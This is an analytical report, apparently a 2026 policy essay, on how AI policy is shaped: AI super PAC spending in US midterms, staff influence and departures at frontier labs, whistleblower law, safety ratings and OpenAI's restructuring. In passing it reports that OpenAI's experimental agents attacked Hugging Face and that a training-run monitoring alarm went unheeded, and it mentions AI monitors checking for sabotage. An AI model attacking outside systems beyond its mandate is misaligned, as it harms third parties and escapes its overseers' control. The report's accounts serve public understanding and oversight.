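Both networks followed a model that the cryptocurrency industry used in 2024. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, raised a very large fund, attacked politicians who favoured strict regulation, and gave money to allies and possible allies in both parties. Crypto groups spent $130 million that year according to White (2026), *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, while CNBC puts Fairshake's spending alone at $200 million. The ads in crucial races didn't mention crypto (Fortune, 2024).

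Fairshake's most famous target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio who lost his seat. Fairshake took credit almost immediately, and Congress later passed a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency. But Trump carried Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might well have lost anyway. The new Congress and president were also friendlier to crypto for reasons that had little to do with Fairshake. Still, Fairshake could deter other politicians as long as they believed it had beaten Brown.

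AI groups also copied the advertising. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad calling the Republican candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The ad never explicitly mentioned AI, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Voters could see the ad without learning what its sponsor wanted from Congress, but other politicians and their staff would probably know.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

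Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, ran for an open House seat in Manhattan. By February 2026, Leading the Future had spent $1.1 million attacking him, and Public First's Democratic arm responded by spending $450,000 to support him (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race*, 2026). By the June 23 vote, the two networks had spent $21.3 million for and against him (Sledge, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). That was 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries.

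Most of this money supported Bores. Sataua reports about $15 million spent for him and $8.1 million against him, slightly more in total than Sledge reports. Rogelberg counts $27 million by including other safety groups. Bores still lost to Micah Lasher, who received 39% of the vote. Lasher had been the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him.

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). On election night, he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either. He will probably vote on AI much as Bores would have, so electing him instead of Bores gains Leading the Future very little in Congress. If its $8 million achieved anything, it was by influencing other politicians.

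Leading the Future supports the RAISE Act as the governor signed it, CNBC reports, and opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter version. State legislators could conclude that they can safely vote for an AI law but risk opposition if they write a strict one.

Deterrence is hard to observe because nobody can count the bills that legislators decided not to write. Bores's allies think the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored California's SB 53, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him "within a few thousand votes" of the seat. Bores said the spending helped elevate AI as an issue.

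Calvin's account leaves out Public First's spending. Bores rose in the polls while one network attacked him and the other spent almost twice as much promoting him, and it is unclear from the polls how much each contributed. Both networks also made AI more visible, so that effect can't be attributed to the attacks alone.

Later events fit Calvin's reading better than the idea that the spending deterred politicians. On the day Bores lost, Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied the White House over an AI transparency bill, won an election for Utah's state senate. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September, and general election candidates tried to appear more in favour of AI safety than their opponents. If the campaign against Bores frightened politicians, it didn't frighten enough of them to prevent this. But the Hugging Face attack and public anger about data centres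 would have pushed politicians in the same direction without any super PAC.

A better test would count sponsors of frontier AI bills in state legislatures before and after June 2026, and compare states where Leading the Future had spent heavily with similar states where it hadn't. State politicians also have other donors to consider. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that AI groups put more than $20 million into state races, most of it from Meta and Google.

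### The general election

After the primaries, the networks spent much more cautiously. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and held $34 million in cash, while Public First had spent $1.1 million. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become and that their support could now hurt a candidate. In a poll of likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support someone backed by an AI super PAC. A rival super PAC that wants tougher rules paid for the poll, and people often tell pollsters they dislike outside money and then vote for their usual party. Still, a network that believed the result would have good reason to stay out of close races.

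The largest exception was South Carolina, where American Mission and a super PAC that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. In *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, Rouhandeh (2026) attributes the support more to the industry's need to keep its remaining allies than to Graham's record on AI.

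The table shows how the two networks did in some of the closest races. It uses figures from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Some of the spending was in the primaries.

| Race | Network | Spending | Did its side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, with a data centre group | $4.8 million for Graham (Republican) | No |
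| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Flint (Republican) | No |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Buckhout (Republican) | No |
| Florida, 25th district | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Moskowitz (Democrat) | Yes |
| Florida, 25th district | Public First | $857,000 for Singer (Republican) | No |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First | $960,000 for Marques (Republican) | No |
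| Colorado, 8th district | Public First | $600,000 against Evans (Republican) | Yes |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Ricketts (Republican) | Yes |

These results align more closely with party than with AI policy. Five of the six Republicans the networks supported lost, and both efforts that favoured a Democrat succeeded, in a year when Democrats won both chambers. Public First called the election a crushing blow to the industry's efforts against regulation, but most of the Republicans it supported also lost. Voters showed a clearer preference on data centres, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

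Molly White, who runs a tracker of technology companies' political money, published a harsher count the morning after the election. The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a result. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Aaron Flint in Montana conceded, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican whom crypto groups supported, also lost, bringing the total to at least 11 losses in 14 races.

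White's totals combine crypto and AI money, and most of the money lost was crypto's. Ohio accounts for about $64 million of the $74.7 million, which crypto groups spent trying to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate. He won. AI money appears in six of the nine losses, and White's figures for those six total only about $7 million. In four of the six, the AI money came from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group that belongs to neither the Leading the Future network nor the Public First network. White's count is therefore strong evidence that crypto had a bad election, but much weaker evidence about how those two networks did.

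Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and has just over $20 million left. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Why win rates mislead

By early July, Leading the Future had backed 26 candidates whose primaries were over, and 25 of them had won. Public First had won 10 of its 11 races. The two networks mostly backed different candidates who were already likely to win, often incumbents. Their win rates are a poor measure of influence over Congress, because two networks with opposing aims can't both have gotten what they wanted from it.

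Fairshake's record shows how safe seats raise a win rate. A Fairshake spokesman told a newsletter that the group had backed winners in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the group's candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half its money went to candidates who lost.

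If Fairshake had spent $150,000 in each of 100 more safe seats, $15 million in total, its win rate on White's numbers would have risen from 91% to 96%, though the money would have changed no results. In 2026, crypto groups made nearly identical purchases of about $150,000 in 26 seats.

According to White's tracker, *Election results*, crypto and AI groups achieved their goal in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%. But 28% of the money they spent on those primaries went to the losing side.

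However, a seat that is safe in November can still have had a close primary. In a heavily Democratic district, the primary effectively decides who goes to Congress, and Sledge found that most of the networks' primary money went to races where the outcome was in doubt. The 5% figure for contested general elections therefore understates the networks' willingness to spend on close races over the whole year.

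On a podcast for The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Sledge suggested that the networks may also spend on safe seats just to have a few friends in Congress, since a few members can sometimes stop a bill. A friend in a safe seat may keep it for decades, which is valuable if AI policy develops slowly. But if AI R&D is automated in 2027, only the members who take office in January will matter.

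### What political scientists have found

Donors prefer likely winners, so comparing winners' spending with losers' will exaggerate the effect of money. The economist Steven Levitt dealt with part of this problem in a 1994 study of House races in which the same two candidates met more than once. Comparing these repeat contests controls for most differences between the candidates. Levitt found that extra spending had a very small effect on the result.

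In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reached a similar conclusion about general elections from 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on which candidate people choose was zero. Persuasion worked better in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. This evidence suggests that the AI networks were right to spend most of their money before the summer, and that the $4.8 million in South Carolina probably changed few votes.

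Campaign donations may have more influence after the election. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. The organisation told only a randomly chosen group of offices that the members were donors. Senior policymakers made themselves available three to four times as often when their offices had been told.

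Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a list of who donated and who got a meeting, but it is evidence about access and doesn't show that anyone changed a vote. The experiment also involved ordinary donors. A member of Congress would presumably be at least as willing to meet a network that had spent half a million dollars on their primary, but the experiment didn't test that.

Access doesn't reliably turn into policy. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington between 1999 and 2002, and found little relationship between a side's resources and whether it got what it wanted. One reason is that rich and poor groups are often on the same side, so the two sides are more evenly matched than their richest members. On most of the issues, policy didn't change, which favoured whoever was defending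 the existing rules.

AI fits this pattern in some ways, since money from Anthropic and Public First's other donors partly offsets Leading the Future's. But which network has the advantage of defending existing rules depends on the issue. Leading the Future has it when it wants to stop Congress from requiring licences for new models. Public First has it when Leading the Future asks Congress to override state laws, because Public First then only has to help block a bill.

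## Influence from inside AI companies

A frontier developer can decide within days whether to use a new model in its own research, while elections and legislation take months or years. Outsiders seldom hear about such a decision beforehand, so the people who can object in time are mostly the company's own staff.

Staff also know things that outsiders don't. Benton (2026) warns in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that a company could lose control of its AI systems without the public finding out. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, so a company can't easily ignore many of them at once. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days, Altman was reinstated and most of the directors who had fired him had left the board.

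That is probably the clearest example of staff power at any AI company, and it had little to do with safety. The employees overruled a board whose job was to put the company's mission ahead of profit. Many employees stood to make money from a share sale that the crisis had put at risk.

### Voice and exit

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways members can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can object from within, which he called voice, or leave, which he called exit. Loyalty makes people try voice for longer before they leave.

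Speaking up inside a company probably works best when executives don't know about a problem, or when fixing it would take little money or effort. It probably works badly when they already know about the danger and believe that competition leaves them no choice. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, described "this atmosphere of almost resignation" among colleagues who had accepted that the AI race would go on.

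Exit should influence a company when it notices the loss, struggles to fill the job, and learns why the person left. A believable threat to leave also strengthens voice, as it did with OpenAI's board. But Hirschman saw that the people who care most about quality, and who would be the best critics, are often the first to leave. If a developer's ten most cautious researchers resign in March, fewer people will argue for caution when the company discusses a release in April.

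People also can't escape some of an organisation's harms by leaving it. A researcher who leaves a frontier developer still lives in a world with its models. Hirschman thought this could keep people in an organisation too long, because the worse it gets, the more dangerous leaving seems. As an alternative, he described resigning in protest and fighting the organisation from outside.

### Advice, policies and refusals

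The easiest way for employees to speak up is to give advice privately. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in a safety test can ask an executive to have the test rerun before a launch. This can work within a day, but the executive can refuse without anyone else knowing.

A written safety policy lasts longer than personal influence and applies to people who never met its author. It may now have some legal force, since California requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But carrying out a policy takes resources. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, but the team reportedly never got it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had increasingly "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Fortune (2024).

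Refusing to do a task works better in a group, because a manager can reassign one person's work but not a whole department's. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. The protest led Google not to renew the contract. Google also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in 2025.

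### From "right to warn" to "Pacing the Frontier"

In May 2024, Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees stood to lose equity they had already earned unless they signed lifelong agreements not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, although he expected this to cost him about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI dropped the practice soon after the story came out.

In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI, and six signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

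- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism;
- not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed.

The next big letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came two years later and looked very different. It has 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, OpenAI's chief research officer, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Of the 20 people listed first, eight work at Anthropic, including Leike. Almost everyone signed before publication. The letter had 1,134 names when it came out on July 28, according to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*.

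The signatories warned that automated AI research could accelerate progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to make a later slowdown possible but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down.

The signatories wrote to the government rather than to their employers because, according to the letter, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. If they had asked OpenAI's management, it would have answered that Google and Anthropic wouldn't stop. Benton adds that companies agreeing among themselves to hold back could face antitrust liability. A government could give them legal cover. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, didn't want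 to wait for the government and wrote that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily.

The letter is weak as a request because it doesn't name an official who should act, set a date or include text a legislator could use. This probably helped it attract senior signatories, because a chief executive could sign without changing any releases. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it officially. The letter is good evidence of what people at these companies believe, but it isn't a case of staff forcing reluctant management to act.

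In September, Amodei called for companies to slow down, and NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that other top AI executives did too. On September 12, Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators more access, as Anthropic was already doing. Around the end of the month, he and Amodei both spoke about the danger at the UN Security Council.

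The letter can't have had much influence on Amodei's position, since he had signed it himself. Between July and September the executives were also dealing with the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack and with Coxon's resignation. The letter may still have helped in the way Schulman hoped, by creating common knowledge. An executive who privately favours slowing down is safer saying so once everyone can see that the chief scientists of rival companies agree. The White House set up a safety accord and a task force in the autumn, but both are domestic, and the signatories had asked for an international effort.

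### David Robinson leaves OpenAI

David Robinson used one of the more promising ways to influence an AI company from inside. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he helped draft its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In October 2026 he resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

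Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. A company that learns this way relies on occasional failures, which is tolerable only while they are small enough to recover from. He argued that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation, and that "the time for trial and error is over" (Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026)).

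A Chinese summary of the essay, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, gives more detail, though in a rather dramatic style. Robinson had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or preventing reactor meltdowns. A monitoring system once raised an alarm about a model in training, but nobody stopped the run for two and a half hours. Robinson concluded that the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company.

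OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It had scrapped a model called Astra 6.1 in late September, for example. But the reply doesn't really answer Robinson, because a company can hold back one model and still be too rushed to notice what is wrong with the next.

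Robinson's verdict deserves some weight because few people were better placed to influence an AI company from inside. But it's only one person's view, and colleagues who think their influence is growing have no reason to write an essay about quitting. People who leave can also return. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on September 9 and sits on the committee with final say over safety decisions, which gives him formal authority that very few employees have.

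### The three dismissals

Two days before Robinson's essay came out, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in. The third, programme manager Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing" that the July letter used.

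The two sides disagree about the reasons. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says he was accused of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and denies sharing any company secrets. Wang says the reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. She says she had been given access to it for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access.

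OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it hasn't disclosed the specifics. It also told NPR that the mishandling of information went beyond the work with an outside evaluator, which suggests this work was at least part of the complaint.

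Outsiders can't tell from this who is right, but the effect on the remaining staff may not depend on who is. An employee who sees a security guard walk a colleague out, apparently over conversations with an auditor the company had invited, will probably be more careful with the next auditor.

The three sent OpenAI's safety leadership a four-page letter urging the company to keep its models easy to monitor, keep its promise to host outside evaluators, and protect open discussion. OpenAI replied that it strongly agreed and was still committed to outside evaluation. OpenAI gave up nothing by saying so, but its reply put a commitment on the public record that reporters and regulators can check.

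### What the law protects

The 2024 signatories pointed out that ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them weren't regulated. A researcher who reported that a model was dangerous could have had little protection if no law forbade building it.

California's SB 53 partly closed this gap. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee who reports a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have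 fired the person anyway.

The gaps are considerable:

- The new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices something alarming may have to rely on older laws.
- The danger has to be extreme, with the potential for more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.
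- Talking to journalists or to an outside evaluator isn't protected.
- A court may take years to decide a case, and by then the model in question will be obsolete.

The OpenAI dismissals show how much the third gap could matter. Even if Korbak's account is correct, what he told METR probably wouldn't count as a protected report, because METR is neither a public authority nor his manager. Anything he told his superiors about the same danger might be protected. Wang might also have to argue about whether a programme manager's job includes managing risk.

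US federal law protects people who report securities fraud, which could cover reports about a company that misleads investors about safety. It does much less for someone reporting a danger that breaks no rule. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would also cover contractors, but Congress hasn't passed it. The European Union goes further in one respect, because its whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects people who go public if official channels have failed or the danger is imminent. But most frontier developers' staff work outside the EU, in California or London.

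### Should safety-minded staff leave?

On October 8, 2026, a week after the news of the dismissals, Yoshua Bengio (2026) appealed in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to the researchers he had trained and those who had built on his work. Bengio is a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind today's AI. He conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. But he argued that their safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal for it, making the next model easier to ship. He also rejected the argument that a responsible company has to beat China or a less responsible rival, because he thinks no country or company is ready to safely build the AI they are racing toward.

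Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety group Redwood Research, had described the opposite case in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He imagined a rushed developer with little interest in the danger and only about ten employees who take it seriously. They couldn't stop a release or make the company spend heavily, but they could put cheap precautions in place, such as having one AI system check another's actions for signs of sabotage, provided these didn't slow their colleagues down much. On this view, outside researchers should prepare precautions that a handful of busy people could install.

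Some of the disagreement is about how replaceable safety researchers are. Suppose a researcher at an AI company catches ten serious flaws a year, and a replacement would catch eight (the numbers are invented). By staying, the researcher catches only two more flaws a year than the replacement would. Leaving is better if they could catch three a year at an outside evaluator that would otherwise leave the post empty. But if the company wouldn't replace them, staying is better, because all ten flaws would otherwise be missed.

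People sometimes apply the replaceability argument selectively. A researcher might claim that quitting wouldn't slow the company, because someone else would do the same work, and also that staying makes a big difference to safety, because nobody else would do it. These claims conflict unless the job combines two kinds of work or the replacement would be equally skilled but less careful. Benton says many safety researchers feel caught because they expect less conscientious people to take over if they or their companies stop.

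The effect of quitting depends heavily on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). When he left, Anthropic lost some capacity to build stronger models but no safety staff. If the person who maintains the monitoring system leaves, the company loses safety staff and can still build stronger models as quickly as before. Bengio's appeal is therefore more convincing for people in Coxon's old job than for the ten people Shlegeris had in mind.

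People who leave also lose access, and AI is progressing so fast that what they know may be out of date within months. Benton responded by joining METR, where he can work on independent checks of the companies. But evaluators see only what a company lets them see, and the three former OpenAI employees feared that the company would use their dismissal to limit METR's access. METR had also relied on Korbak as its contact inside OpenAI, so outside scrutiny still needs cooperative employees.

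Another worry is that safety staff lend a company credibility by staying. A legislator may assume that a company can't be too reckless if so many worried people choose to work there. Staff can limit this effect by speaking openly about the risks, as Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did when he backed Coxon's warning. Stanciuc reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and said Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

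Money makes it hard for insiders to judge whether to stay, since someone whose savings are mostly company shares has a strong reason to conclude that they should. Love of the work can have a similar effect, and Bengio admits that it led him to play down the danger for years. To guard against this, a researcher could write down now which events would make them leave, and show the list to a friend outside the company. Bengio has an interest too, although a less lucrative one, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI. He told his readers that it lacks "time, and people like you".

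The record of people who have left is mixed.

| Who left | What they did | Visible result |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Refused to sign away the right to criticise | OpenAI dropped the agreements |
| Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Criticised the company's priorities and joined Anthropic | No clear change at OpenAI |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Warned the public about extinction | Intense attention in Congress, but no federal law by early December |
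| Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Criticised the company's safety culture | OpenAI defended its approach |

Kokotajlo got the clearest result. He had objected to a specific practice that the company could end at once and found embarrassing to defend. The others criticised a whole strategy, which a company can't change in a week even if it wants to. Some departures are even less likely to change anything. In February 2026, Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic after writing about constant "pressures to set aside what matters most", and planned to become "invisible" and study poetry (Tech Brew, 2026).

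Whether people should stay at AI companies also depends on AI timelines. Bengio doubts that governments will regulate in time. If he's right and AI R&D is fully automated in 2027, the companies' own precautions may be almost the only safeguards, and the people able to improve them should mostly stay. LawZero has more than $200 million from Canada and Germany, but it would have only months to produce an alternative. If automation comes in 2035, people who leave now would have years to build up evaluators, regulators and safer kinds of AI. A large group leaving together could matter on either timeline. OpenAI's board reinstated Sam Altman in 2023 after most employees threatened to quit, but nobody has organised a group departure over safety.

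### Why most internal influence stays hidden

If a researcher persuades an executive to delay a launch by two weeks, the public sees only the launch date. The researcher usually can't talk about it because of confidentiality agreements, and may not want to embarrass the executive by claiming credit. The company may later present the delay as evidence of its own caution.

Public evidence about influence from inside AI companies is skewed. Staff who fail to influence decisions are more likely to quit and write about it, while those who succeed tend to stay and keep quiet, so essays by former staff probably make internal influence look weaker than it is. Company statements have the opposite bias, because companies rarely announce that they ignored a warning.

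Outsiders can sometimes see more of what happens inside a company. Lawyers in a case like California's against OpenAI can demand internal messages, which might show who objected to a test and what happened next. Evaluators with roughly an employee's access could compare what safety staff recommended with what executives decided for each launch. Companies could also publish how many times safety staff asked for a delay in the past year, and how many times they got one, without revealing technical secrets.

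## Pressure on AI companies from outside

Although people outside a frontier developer can't cancel a training run or dismiss its chief executive, they can make a choice less attractive to the company by damaging its reputation, involving the law, or persuading investors and customers to take their money elsewhere.

Outside pressure has to cost an AI company a lot to matter. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at that rate. Outsiders have more leverage when they threaten something a company can't buy, such as a regulator's consent to a deal.

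### Safety ratings

The best-known rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. The summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathers public documents and sends each company a survey. Seven AI researchers and governance specialists then grade every company from A to F in each domain, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence. The institute averages their grades and keeps the individual ones confidential.

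Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The table shows the top four companies' grades in each domain.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
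|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ |

The top three companies did best on sharing information and worst on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of far more capable AI. A company can therefore raise its overall grade by publishing more, without improving on existential safety, the hardest problem.

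A company that dislikes its grade could also object to the panel, because one reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, which sponsored SB 53. A bigger limitation is that the grades don't certify that a company's models are safe. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The next month, OpenAI's experimental agents attacked Hugging Face. The institute's written advice was more useful here than the grade, because it had told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using models internally before using them widely.

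The advice to other companies is similarly specific. The advice to Google DeepMind, for example, is to make clear which internal body can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. Anyone can check in the next edition whether the company has done so.

The clearest response to the index so far is that five companies answered the institute's survey for the first time for the December 2025 edition, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The index almost certainly caused this, because the companies had no other reason to fill in the survey. It is a small response, though, since answering a survey takes little effort.

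Larger changes are harder to credit to the index. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. But legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching at the time, and four other companies also published or updated frameworks, including xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh. Grades at the top have improved since the first edition in 2024. In that edition, Anthropic got a C and the other five companies got D+ or lower, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. Part of the improvement could come from changes in what the institute measures.

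### Promises to the White House

Researchers can also check whether companies keep their promises. Sixteen companies, most of them in 2023, made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and each scored at least 60%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights from theft.

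These scores measure disclosure, so they may be unfair to a company that keeps its promises without publicizing it. Companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail, for example. Apple also made its commitments a year after the first companies did. And the study can't show what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing.

Its criticism of the White House is more convincing. Many commitments were so vague that it was unclear what a company had to do, and nobody set up a way to monitor them or inform the public. Two years later, outsiders still couldn't tell from public information what many of the companies had done. Anyone asking a company for a promise should therefore ask it to publish evidence of compliance by a set date. The White House did some of this in 2024, when it asked companies for commitments on sexual images made or shared without consent.

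Companies don't reliably become more open over time, either. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of foundation models, the large models that underlie most AI products, became less transparent in 2025 after improving the year before.

### The campaign over OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015. It later created a for-profit company under the charity's control, with a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024, it proposed a new structure in which the charity would no longer oversee the business.

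A charity has to use its assets for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general enforce this. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so Kathy Jennings in Delaware and Rob Bonta in California could both challenge the plan.

In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and others published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, asking both attorneys general to stop the conversion and keep the non-profit in control. Californian charities and labour groups separately petitioned Bonta to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. On May 5, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all, but it didn't concede the legal argument. Ten days later, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta that it was meeting its obligations and that many of the arguments in a petition against it "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

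OpenAI had a strong reason to avoid a long dispute. SoftBank had agreed to invest $40 billion, but half of that depended on the restructuring. The attorneys general could therefore put $20 billion at risk by taking a long time, without having to win in court.

They settled in October. Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on October 27, which the California Attorney General (2025) published, and Jennings announced a day later that she would not object (Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025)). The for-profit company became a public benefit corporation. Under the final arrangements:

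- the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the corporation's directors;
- the directors must put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in decisions about safety and security;
- a safety committee of the foundation can stop the release of a model;
- the attorneys general get regular meetings with the foundation's board and senior staff, and 21 days' notice of major changes;
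- OpenAI stays in California.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions. The campaigners called the outcome a substantial improvement on the original plan but still "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission".

They had several reasons to be disappointed. The mission comes first only in decisions about safety and security, so the directors can still weigh it against profit when they decide what to sell or how to lobby. The foundation got about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion at the time, while Microsoft, employees and other investors got the rest. The restructuring also removed the cap on investors' returns. The foundation would have received the profits above that cap, which could have been enormous if AI transformed the economy.

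The foundation's independence was another weak point, because mostly the same people sat on its board and the company's. *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (CalMatters, 2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer when CalMatters asked what would keep the foundation independent.

The campaigners probably strengthened the officials' position and helped determine what they asked for. OpenAI changed its plan less than two weeks after the open letter came out, and it said it had listened to civic leaders as well as to the two attorneys general. But Jennings had begun her review more than a year before the settlement, so she was already examining the plan when the letter came out, and Elon Musk was also suing OpenAI over the same issue. The letter would have been much easier to ignore without officials who could block the deal.

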